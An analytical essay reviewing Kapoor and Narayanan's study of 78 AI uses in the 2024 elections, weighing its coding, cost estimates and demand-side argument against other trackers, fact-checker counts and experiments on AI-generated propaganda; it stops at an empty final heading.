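# "We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes": Kapoor and Narayanan on AI misinformation in the 2024 elections

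## What was feared in 2024 and what the essay claimed

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 recorded uses of AI in the 2024 elections and concluded that December that political misinformation is not an AI problem. They argued that falsehoods succeed because people are ready to believe them, and that a tool that makes falsehoods cheaper to produce changes little. Their essay, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, appeared on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, and in their newsletter.

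Kapoor and Narayanan use "misinformation" only for outright false information, not for slanted stories built from true facts. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. They use "deepfake" more loosely in their title, since some of the 78 cases are chatbot errors or openly declared translations. A cheap fake misleads without AI, for example by slowing a recording down, cutting out a word, staging a scene with actors or putting a false caption on an old picture.

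### The fears

About 3.7 billion people in 72 countries were eligible to vote in elections in 2024, according to Schneier on Security (2024). By then, almost anyone could use generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, voices or video on request.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked "misinformation and disinformation" as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. Kapoor and Narayanan open by quoting the Forum's article *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024). The ranking is based on a September 2023 survey of over 1,400 experts, policy-makers and business leaders, according to the Forum's press release *Global Risks 2024* (2024). It is weaker evidence of alarm about AI than it appears, because the top item covered falsehood of every kind, and a separate item, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", ranked only 29th over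 two years and sixth over ten. But the same report also ranked AI-generated misinformation second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024 itself, as Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler note in an analysis for the Munich Security Conference (2024).

Some experts were much blunter. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, told Fortune (2023) that it was hard to see how AI-generated misinformation would not become "a major force in the next election". His reasoning was based on cost. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, he wrote that Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month in 2016, whereas anyone could now own a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000, and the price would drop further. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) ran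 in December, Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", such as fake footage of President Biden on the way to hospital or of a run on the banks. He also said, "I can't prove that. I hope to be proven wrong."

The public was worried too. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reported that 58% of 1,017 American adults polled in October 2023 were concerned that AI would increase the spread of false information during the presidential election. In September 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about fake or misleading AI content on the candidates, with nearly identical shares in both parties.

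By December most people who had followed the elections agreed that the predicted wave of AI misinformation had not come. Tuquero's *'Not the AI election'* (2024), a retrospective for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that viral falsehoods in the US campaign relied on text posts and out-of-context images. The researcher Sam Stockwell, quoted in Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024), saw malicious uses of AI in most major elections but no evidence that they had measurably affected a result. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay thus started from a fairly common observation, but explained it in a less common way. Others credited new laws, company safeguards or the immaturity of the tools, while Kapoor and Narayanan held that AI had never been what mattered.

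### The authors and their predictions of 2023

Kapoor was then a doctoral candidate at Princeton. Narayanan, a professor there, had been a visiting researcher at the Knight Institute in 2022–23. Their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, shared its name with their 2024 book and criticized dubious AI products. They renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. In *At a glance* (2026), they still list the deepfakes essay among their most important.

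They had taken this position well before the elections. In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate text), and offered it to researchers on request. A week later someone leaked it. The 2024 essay calls this an open release, but their own account from March 2023, *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, describes a leak. They pointed out there that slightly weaker models had been freely available for years. Outside one research study, nobody seemed to have documented a malicious use, although cheating by students and bot-written filler on websites had come to light easily. They took this as a sign that the cost of writing lies was not what limited influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape opinion, often by a state. They hedged ("We could be wrong about this") and proposed a test: if there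 were still no reports of misuse in the months after the leak, people should rethink the risk.

*How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a longer essay published that June, argued that the bottleneck for misinformation is distribution, or getting content in front of people, rather than making it. Its example was a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account behind it had a blue check mark on Twitter and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well.

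A remark from March 2023 fits poorly with the later essay. Two research papers had stressed that a personalised conversation can persuade much better than a one-off message, and Kapoor and Narayanan called this kind of persuasion "probably the biggest threat" from language models for disinformation and fraud. A chatbot that argues with one voter at a time produces no deepfake for a journalist to find. In the 2024 essay, they say only that they have seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion using language models.

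### The three claims

The 78 cases come from WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that half of these uses were not deceptive. They count a use as deceptive if someone intended it to make viewers believe something false, which includes a cloned voice that attributes invented words to a candidate but not a parody. They also claim that the content in the deceptive half could have been produced without AI for a few hundred dollars apiece at most.

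The essay's third claim is that looking at the demand for misinformation explains more than looking at the supply, and points to better remedies. Supply is the making of false content and the people who make it: partisans, states and anyone who earns money from clicks. Demand is people's readiness to seek, accept and share false content that fits their worldview. Kapoor and Narayanan say attempts to fix the problem have focused almost entirely on supply.

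The essay's argument depends mostly on this last claim. Suppose a fake costs $300 without AI and nothing with it. That saving would matter a good deal if ten times as many fakes persuaded ten times as many people. It is unimportant only if the fakes' effect is already limited by how many people are willing to believe them, and counting or pricing fakes can't establish that. Someone could accept the first two claims and still think AI makes political misinformation worse.

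Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that curbing AI content will not repair public information. They point instead to political polarisation, mistrust of the media and the collapse of newspaper revenue. They suspect that blaming AI is "comforting" because it makes a diffuse problem seem to have a specific solution.

### What they set aside

Kapoor and Narayanan name non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material as real dangers of AI fakes, but leave them out of the essay as a different subject. They also exclude financial scams, though WIRED's list includes four in which fraudsters used deepfake videos of politicians. Their reason is that a more sophisticated video could well make a scam more convincing. In June 2023 they had already acknowledged that voice cloning gave fraudsters a new tool and that a scam can do harm without reaching a mass audience.

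The third exclusion is harder to justify. It is the liar's dividend, the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-made. Tuquero recounts Donald Trump's false claim that AI had generated a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters, and Carr and Köhler cite an Indian candidate who called a recording of himself a deepfake although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. Such denials are false statements made for political ends, so they fit Kapoor and Narayanan's own definition of misinformation, and they are plausible only because people know deepfakes exist. Excluding them makes the essay's title easier to defend.

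### Earlier alarms

Kapoor and Narayanan explain why the fear keeps coming back by going through a century of similar ones, beginning with photo retouching. In 1911 tourists in Washington could buy fake photographs of themselves with President Taft. The next year a fugitive wanted for people trafficking turned out to have one, which he had reportedly used to win his victims' trust. That July, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced a bill against making, selling or showing a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of anyone without permission, with penalties of up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. The Senate apparently never voted on it, according to Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos*. The episode is a loose precedent, because the bill had little to do with elections and the abuse that prompted it was apparently real.

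GPT-2 is a closer fit. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of this language model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles first among the misuses OpenAI feared, ahead of impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. Nine months later the company released the model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. But it added that misuse would become more likely if the output of such systems grew "more reliable and coherent", a condition the essay leaves out. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said the firm was "not sounding the alarm" yet but might after two or three more years of progress, as The Week reported in *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*.

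*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collects about a dozen warnings made before the vote. Senator Marco Rubio compared a realistic fake video to aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons as a means of threatening the country, and the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney thought deepfakes "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Malicious political deepfakes played almost no part in the campaign. The release of LLaMA in 2023 set off the next round of warnings, although some were about other things. According to CyberScoop, Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, feared that someone would discover "a genuinely dangerous feature" in a widely distributed model. Kapoor and Narayanan's list ends with the arrival of AI image editing on smartphones in 2024.

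### How far the record reaches

Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to answer the obvious objection that better tools will eventually do the damage earlier ones did not. The history is some evidence against that objection, since the cost of producing fluent false text fell to almost nothing between 2019 and 2024 and nobody has shown that such text decided an election. Anyone who predicts a surge of misinformation from low cost alone has to explain why earlier drops in cost did not bring one.

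The record contains fewer failed predictions than it seems to. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was conditional on better models, which did not yet exist in 2019. In 2020, hardly anyone could make a convincing deepfake without skill, data and money. The 2024 elections were arguably the first proper test of the fear, because good tools were by then widely available, so the history amounts to roughly one test rather than five. The record also leaves out alarms from the same years about sexual deepfakes and cloned voices, harms that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say did arrive.

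The warnings may also have worked. Meneses argues that they did in 2020. He says Facebook and Twitter adopted rules against manipulated media, California and Texas passed laws, the public grew warier, and would-be forgers had reason to doubt that a deepfake was worth the trouble. He adds that other countries cannot count on the same result. Tuquero reports something similar for 2024, when sixteen US states legislated on AI in elections, and Meta's and OpenAI's tools blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a determined forger could have used a leaked or open model, with no company to block the request. It may still be a large part of it, since most people use the most convenient tool.

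Carr and Köhler give four reasons why AI disinformation "fell flat" in 2024: laws and company rules, caution among campaign professionals, voters who had already made up their minds, and technology that was not yet good enough. Only the third resembles the structural cause Kapoor and Narayanan rely on. The others may not last, because rules can lapse, norms can erode, and the technology was certain to improve. The record for 2024 is also incomplete. David Evan Harris, who studies AI misinformation at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that a full account may never exist unless governments make the platforms cooperate.

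Kapoor and Narayanan cite past false alarms, but they also argue that better tools will not change the outcome because AI does nothing to increase demand for misinformation. That argument does not depend on the earlier worries about GPT-2. In September 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had "not materialized". They also repeated their forecast that future AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, a claim that experiments can help test.

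## The 78 cases: how they were counted, coded and priced

WIRED set out to record every use of AI around the more than 60 elections of 2024 but published a smaller selection, as Isabel Linzer notes in her comparison of eight such trackers. Her comparison was for Vesteinsson's *Adaptation and Innovation* (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Each WIRED entry has an image, a short description, a date and a link to a source. WIRED invited readers to send in examples, but other trackers that did so received few submissions or none. A case probably got onto the list because a journalist, fact-checker or researcher had already noticed the AI and written about it.

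Some of the 78 entries cover more than one fake. One is a single phone recording, while another covers several months of generated images from an Italian far-right party, and a third covers a wave of AI videos on TikTok before the British election. Twenty-four entries come from the United States and ten from India. At least one, a faked Slovak recording, is from an election held in September 2023.

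### Coding intent

Kapoor and Narayanan's full table, on a Princeton University website, lists each case's country, its purpose (such as "campaigning" or "sow discord/confusion") and whether the intent was deceptive. A recount shows that 39 of the 78 cases are marked as deceptive. Without the four financial scams, it is 35 of 74 political cases, or 47%.

The essay's introduction originally stated that most AI use was not deceptive. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a correction with the essay that changes "most" to 39 of 78 cases, or 39 of 74 without the scams. The original wording was therefore true only of the 74 political cases, by 39 to 35.

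The figures for campaigning contain a smaller error. The essay reports that 19 of 22 such uses were meant to improve campaign material and not to mislead, but the table lists 20 of 23. Either way, three are deceptive: Donald Trump's images of Taylor Swift and her fans, fake pictures of Trump with Black voters, and fake pictures of Joe Biden in military fatigues. The category is a bigger problem. Swift's false endorsement of Trump counts as campaigning, whereas false endorsements of South African parties by Trump and the rapper Eminem count as "voting misinformation". If misleading material tends to be put in other categories, campaigning will look honest partly because of how the cases were sorted. Adding the two South African cases would lower the honest share from 87% to 80%.

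Some of the codings are hard to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan marked one video as non-deceptive, although their table describes it as "falsely" showing the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister. Perhaps they took it as a supporter's fantasy, but they count invented speech by a candidate as deceptive, and a false oath of office seems close to that. They also coded a deepfake of Xi Jinping appearing to support Taiwan's elections as trolling without deceptive intent, but coded one of a US congressman backing a Taiwanese party as deceptive.

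The table also has a "no" under deception for the Alternative for Germany's use of an AI-manipulated image in hateful advertisements. That may be right, unless viewers were meant to take the image for a photograph of a real event rather than an expression of contempt. The sexual deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is another "no", which makes some sense because such a fake can humiliate its target even if nobody believes it. But the table marks a fake that portrays Kamala Harris as a sex worker as deceptive. It also lists a fake news website aimed at the US election under "overreliance", the heading for chatbots that gave users wrong answers.

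Recoding Gandhi, the German image and Ocasio-Cortez as deceptive would bring the deceptive cases to 42 of 78, or 54%. Adding the Xi clip and the fake news site would bring them to 44, or 56%. There is also an error in the other direction, since Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video WIRED had listed as AI used a hired actor. They report no second coder and no measure of agreement, both of which are desirable when judging strangers' intentions. Still, "about half" holds under any reasonable recoding. The non-deceptive half includes sexual abuse, hateful advertising and chatbots that misinformed voters, so it shouldn't be read as harmless.

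### What the fakes would have cost without AI

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan named a way to produce similar content without AI and looked up its price, often on a freelance marketplace or a voice-over agency's website.

| Case | Substitute without AI | Listed price |
|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Biden impersonator and an editor | $200 an hour, plus under $60 an hour |
| "Swifties for Trump" images | Printed T-shirts handed out at a rally | $200 |
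| Slovak audio | Voice actor and video editor | $200 and $50 an hour |
| Ghanaian bot network | Hired disinformation writers | $300 a month |
| Iranian and Rwandan text campaigns | Synonym-swapping website and an editor | $99 a year, plus $9 to $24 a page |

The cost estimates are rough. Most come to "a few hundred dollars" only if each person works for about an hour, which seems short for a convincing video. A few list "face cloning" as the substitute for AI, although face cloning is normally done with AI. But even with two or three times the hours, most single fakes would cost less than $1,000, which nearly anyone who wants to disrupt an election could afford.

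The Biden robocall is the easiest case to check, because the cost with AI is also known. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got a call in which an AI copy of Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Tuquero. An impersonator and an editor would have cost up to $260 for an hour's work, so AI made the recording a couple of hundred times cheaper, but the saving was only about $250. The consultant, who still had to hire someone to make the recording with AI, later faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The saving probably did not affect the decision to make the call.

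Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that the call worked, since a recipient would have to believe that the president was personally phoning to discourage a vote. But campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, and a voter only had to think this was one of them. Their stronger argument is that the call was a fixed recording, which an impersonator could have made just as well. The comparison would fail for a cloned voice that could hold a conversation, because a thousand five-minute conversations would take an impersonator 83 hours and cost nearly $17,000 at the table's rate.

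Text has the same problem. At $9 to $24 a page, 1,000 pages would cost $9,000 to $24,000, and the cost would pass $300 between the 13th and 34th pages. "No more than a few hundred dollars" therefore describes a single item rather than a mass campaign, but the table applies it to campaigns by Iran and on behalf of Rwanda's president. A government can easily afford $24,000, so the saving matters more to a small group without state backing, which could not have paid for 1,000 pages before and now can.

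The non-AI substitute for the Swift images is not quite equivalent. Trump shared pictures on Truth Social implying that Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were flocking to his rallies. Some showed AI-generated women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Two were photographs of a real supporter, one post carried a "satire" label, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell whether the picture of Swift herself came from AI or ordinary editing software. They suggest, correctly, that someone could have added text to an existing photograph of her. They also suggest handing out T-shirts at a rally, but photographs of real people in free shirts would be misleading evidence of a real event, not outright falsehood. The images probably mattered because of Trump's following, which did not depend on AI.

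False endorsements were common with or without AI. Nearly a fifth of the false claims in the News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* exaggerated a candidate's popularity, and Swift was the celebrity most often misused.

The cost estimate is least informative in the Slovak case. In the days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, audio clips spread in which the leader of the liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer, according to *Spitting Images*, the German Marshall Fund's map of election deepfakes. Fortune (2024) reported that audio is especially hard to verify because it lacks the visual flaws that give away a fake picture. The table puts the cost of making the clips without AI at $250, for an hour's acting and editing. This shows that a forger could have tried the same trick without AI, but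 it doesn't measure whether the clips changed any votes.

### What the list leaves out

Three New York University researchers, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), challenge the essay most directly in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. They quote the essay's title among the conclusions they call "impetuous". They agree that the worst predictions failed, but argue that nobody has the data to say much more than that. They had learned this by trying to collect the data themselves.

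They worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to build an archive of AI in political communication, hoping campaigns would send in their own material. Very few did, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. Research assistants then looked through Google's and Meta's advertising archives for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They had to do this by hand because the platforms had left the label out of the data that researchers can download. The team collected 71 examples.

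A reader who claimed to be a WIRED contributor made a similar objection under Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter version of the essay, saying that the list contains only known AI content and so leaves out any fake good enough to pass as real. Commenters there also faulted the essay for omitting the AI images of failed hurricane relief that Republican politicians had begged their constituents to stop sharing. The images are not in the table. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told Tuquero that AI did not drive the falsehoods about hurricane relief, so including the images might not have changed the essay's conclusion. Still, their omission is awkward, because they were a conspicuous use of AI in the most closely watched election of the year.

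Kapoor and Narayanan answer the sampling objection in a footnote. They grant that the low total could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that the database has many gaps. They support the first reading by pointing out that other trackers found similar numbers, such as the German Marshall Fund's 133 entries.

This is weak support, because both trackers list what the press noticed, so they will be about the same length however many deepfakes the press missed. The German Marshall Fund includes a deepfake only if it has drawn attention from the media, experts or fact-checkers. It also relies mainly on English-language coverage, leaves out generated text, and counts several deepfakes with the same story as one entry.

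Half may be too high an estimate of the deceptive share, though, because reporters look for scandal and a candidate who uses AI to tidy up a leaflet is not news. According to Vesteinsson, most of the harmful uses in the New York University archive had already been in the press, while the researchers' own searches mainly turned up bland, non-deceptive ones. The count of 78 is far too low as a measure of AI use, so the objection to how the cases were selected weakens any claim that AI content was rare more than it weakens the claim that much of it was innocent.

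### Other trackers and the fact-checkers

Trackers that use different rules get different results. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zurich, collected 215 incidents for *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). It covered all 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024 and found incidents in 80% of them. IPIE (2025) classed 69% of the incidents as harmful, but this is not directly comparable with the essay's finding that half of its cases were deceptive, because harm is a wider category and would include a hateful image that fooled nobody. The panel also worked from media reports, and its lead scientist spoke of how incidents "were portrayed". Perhaps its most useful figure is that 46% of incidents had no known source, since it is difficult to code the intention behind a fake when nobody knows who made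 it.

Purdue University's database covers more than elections and goes back to 2017. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, say coders start from news reports of prominent deepfakes and follow the links to others. A single item can have several purposes, such as satire and damage to a reputation, and the researchers acknowledge that coders have to infer them. Brennen and colleagues put the collection at just under 500 examples, and Vesteinsson at over 700 records, including cheap fakes and genuine material that people had called fake. Satire was the most common purpose. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined two trackers and sorted the cases into seven uses, including informing, dissenting, defaming and impersonating, which is probably fairer than a yes-or-no label.

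Judging whether AI was an important source of falsehood requires counting how many falsehoods involved AI. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, did this for the US presidential race. According to its *Track the trends*, AI had a part in 45 of the first 672 false items it catalogued, or 7%. The final share was 6% of 941 items. The essay cites the project's finding that cheap fakes outnumbered AI content seven to one. The most common technique, with 147 items, was to assert something false without offering evidence.

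Fact-checkers in India found much the same. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, reviewed 258 election fact-checks that the Indian site BOOM published between March and May 2024. Twelve involved AI fabrications, while 111 involved old or unrelated footage passed off as new. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 items over a similar period and also found that cheap fakes, edited videos and old footage were the most common tools. In Bangladesh, according to the essay, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one.

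These counts are the best evidence for the essay's second claim, because organisations working separately in different countries found AI in a small minority of cases. But fact-checkers choose what to check, and they cannot easily tell whether a chatbot wrote a false post, so AI text will be missing from their totals. Meta's often-quoted figure is weaker evidence. The company said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation, but that total includes falsehoods unrelated to politics, so the figure doesn't show AI's share of political falsehoods.

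### Counting posts instead of reports

Researchers can avoid relying on press coverage by running a detector over a large body of posts. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, did this with 24.7 million posts about the US election from July to September 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to classify each image as AI-generated or not. It flagged about 12% of those it could classify, or more than a quarter of a million images. A separate detector flagged 1.4% of the texts.

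With this many real images, even a low error rate in the detector matters. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6% for the method. If the first figure means that 6.5% of real images were wrongly flagged, the true share of AI images would be closer to 6% than 12%. That would still leave well over 100,000 AI images, so the 78 cases are a very small and unusual sample.

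*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,526 election images on Instagram from April to August 2024 and found that 5.2% were AI-generated. Many of these were obvious jokes or tributes, such as Trump on a film poster or Biden's head on a cyborg. Neither this study nor the one on X measured how many images were meant to deceive, so their totals can't be compared with the essay's 39. They do show that AI content was common, and most of it never became a news story.

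Gueorguieva and colleagues also cast some doubt on how openly campaigns use AI. They ran AI detectors over material from 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025, and flagged 6.1% of images and 7.6% of texts. In a sample of 505 posts on X with flagged images, they found no disclosure by either the candidate or the platform. An undisclosed illustration isn't necessarily a lie, but several of the essay's reassuring examples involve openly declared AI, which is the most likely kind to be recorded by a tracker. In one, a candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read out.

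None of these totals measures how many people saw the content. The study of X found that about 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them. On Instagram, AI images drew fewer likes and comments than other election posts, unless someone had turned them into memes. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classed 5.9% of election images as deepfakes, but the harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X.

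## Whether demand is the limit: the argument and the experiments

Harmful deepfakes in Canada drew few views even though almost anyone could make them, which is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan's third claim predicts. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they observe that people look for information that fits their worldview, and that some of what they find is false. False stories therefore do best among people who already agree with their general message. These people check the stories less carefully, and some knowingly share falsehoods. People on the other side are extremely hard to convince, whatever tools the forger used. New fakes also compete with older ones for the same viewers' limited attention. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that extra misinformation will mainly reach a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of it. This would explain why even video game footage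 can work as propaganda.

Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument, that distribution is the bottleneck, is separate because it concerns whether a fake reaches people at all, not what people do with it. It depends on AI not making distribution easier, and a concession in their June 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute weakens that premise. They wrote that on platforms like TikTok, where an algorithm picks the videos, a video's content matters and not who made it, and that some synthetic videos had already reached tens of millions of views. They were writing about entertainment, but a propagandist could also post hundreds of cheap videos and see which one the algorithm picks up, in which case cheaper production would make distribution easier.

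They also say that the demand argument may fit best in polarised, close races where the main parties are equally able to reach voters, because those voters already get all the misinformation they want. This is a large restriction, since it leaves out many primaries and local races, referendums on unfamiliar questions, and countries where one party dominates the media. WIRED's list doesn't measure demand, so the 78 cases can't show whether the argument holds even in the races where it may fit best.

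### Evidence that persuasion is hard

Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest support for this argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review the Knight Institute also published. They point out that a flood of AI misinformation matters only if people see it and it persuades them. They consider attention the main bottleneck, since voters in a campaign already have more messages than they can take in.

Their evidence on persuasion comes mostly from political advertising. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. In a separate trial, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political adverts from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before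 the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

These strong results make it hard to believe that an anonymous forger could easily do what well-funded campaigns cannot. They are less informative about a shocking fake appearing two days before a vote, because adverts rarely give voters startling news about a candidate.

Simon and Altay also review research on demand for misinformation. People with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, and exposure to false content is generally low and concentrated among a small fringe who look for it. Some people share stories they only half believe, because the stories would be interesting if true or because they want to disrupt a social order they feel denies them respect. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate.

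Several studies of deepfakes also support the argument that demand is the limit. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Participants tended to doubt a scandal if it hurt their own party, whatever the evidence, though the videos were made with 2020 technology. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined online comments about an AI-generated recording in Sudan. Of these, 37% expressed distrust of the source and only 10.3% mentioned AI. Some commenters believed the recording but rejected the story that came with it. In Canada, Livernoche and colleagues flagged 9.2% of the images shared by right-leaning accounts as deepfakes, compared with 3.9% for left-leaning ones. Both sides had the same tools, so the difference probably came from what people wanted to share.

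None of this shows that demand is fixed. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements raised belief in them among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. They take this as a sign that repetition has limited power. The result also suggests that supplying more falsehoods to sympathetic people can strengthen their belief and widen the gap between the two groups, even if nobody changes sides.

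### Other explanations for a quiet 2024

People may also have made few deceptive fakes because they feared the consequences. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) bases this explanation on 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, about 64 hours in all. In Taiwan, in the weeks around the January 2024 election, the researchers spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation. In India, just after the vote that June, they also interviewed people who make political content, such as consultants, influencers and advertisers.

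The Indian creators worried about the law. One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest, and several founders of AI companies said they had turned down "unethical" requests. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes synthetic media for clients, began adding a visible watermark after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress. In Taiwan, people could go to prison for distributing deepfakes of candidates. New state laws may have made American campaigns similarly cautious, though interviews in India can't establish that.

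Reputation was also an obstacle. The founder of a social media marketing firm said he would get no more work if others in his small industry caught him doing something shady. Social context was another obstacle. A fact-checker in Taiwan knew that a video of an American politician endorsing a local party was fake because a real endorsement would have been international news.

Daepp and colleagues dispute explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, and cite Kapoor and Narayanan's essay as an example. Skilled operators avoided company safeguards by running open models on their own machines. Campaigns got around the distribution problem by paying influencers and content farms or by messaging voters directly, in what Daepp and colleagues call a "grey market for distribution". This is a good objection to the claim that distribution is a bottleneck, at least for anyone with money. The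 objection about cost is weaker, because Kapoor and Narayanan said that fakes were cheap to make even without AI, not that high costs held deepfakes back.

Daepp and colleagues are closer to Kapoor and Narayanan on demand than they suggest. They reject saturated demand as an explanation for the shortage of deepfakes, but they also found that a fake had to fit what people already thought plausible. Fear of prosecution can explain why people made few fakes, and limited demand can explain why those fakes had little effect. The difference matters for forecasts because weaker enforcement would bring more deepfakes if fear was the main restraint, but on Kapoor and Narayanan's account even a large increase would have little effect.

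Sexual deepfakes and scam adverts spread widely while political deepfakes stayed rare, although the tools were similar. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to scammers already breaking the law and having no long-term reputation to protect. That is plausible, but scams and sexual images also meet a different demand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fearing legal or reputational consequences. Such fear also can't explain the behaviour of foreign states and anonymous troll groups, which local law barely affects. The interviews are biased too, because creators had a reason to present themselves as scrupulous, and Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan and few ordinary viewers anywhere.

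### Influence without deception

Much of the AI content in India was not meant to fool anyone. One consultant said his team had made a candidate's picture "more cartoony" on purpose, and that people who understood the message did not care whether the image was real. In a famous example from Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of many human rights abuses, won the presidency in 2024 after a campaign that used AI to show him as a likeable cartoon avatar.

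Kapoor and Narayanan note that the cartoon avatar would have cost very little with or without AI. They say its impact depended on whether the press was free to promote competing accounts of the candidate. They are right about the cost, and they don't estimate how many votes the avatar won. But the demand argument applies poorly to this kind of influence, because voters can find a cartoon charming without sharing the worldview behind it, and fact-checkers can't refute it.

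A large volume of posts can also have an effect without persuading anyone of a particular falsehood. Daepp and colleagues describe the use of AI to reword one message many times, so that paid posts look like the views of many separate people. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake reworded posts for a real consensus than identical ones. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared floods of such posts to an attack that overloads a website until real users can't get in. If attention is scarce, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, using it up with junk can be a tactic in itself.

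A deepfake can influence viewers even when they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports experiments in which videos still affected people's judgement after a warning that the videos were AI-generated. Sorting cases by deceptive intent, as Kapoor and Narayanan did, therefore misses some of this influence.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

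DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation, stirred up partisan hostility in the United States, often by slanting real news. Its operators fed stories from Fox News and other outlets to a language model. The model's notes sometimes remained in the published text, including one describing the article as favouring Republicans and Trump and showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of misinformation excludes this kind of slant.

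*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's output before and after it switched to AI on about 20 September 2023, using 22,889 articles from April to November of that year. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then asked 880 American adults to read articles about the war in Ukraine. Both the older and the AI-assisted articles made readers more likely to agree with the author, with no significant difference between the two, and readers found the site equally credible with either.

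This tests the premise about supply. AI let a real operation produce more without losing quality, although Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time. Lower costs can't fully explain the increase, because the operators had previously copied articles almost word for word, which was already nearly free. AI also let them take a mainstream or Russian-language story and give it the slant they wanted.

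The study has no figures on how many people read the site before or after the switch, so it doesn't test the premises about attention and demand. The site's best-known success was an invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted and the AI articles as mainly a backdrop that made the site look real.

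### Chatbots that change voters' views

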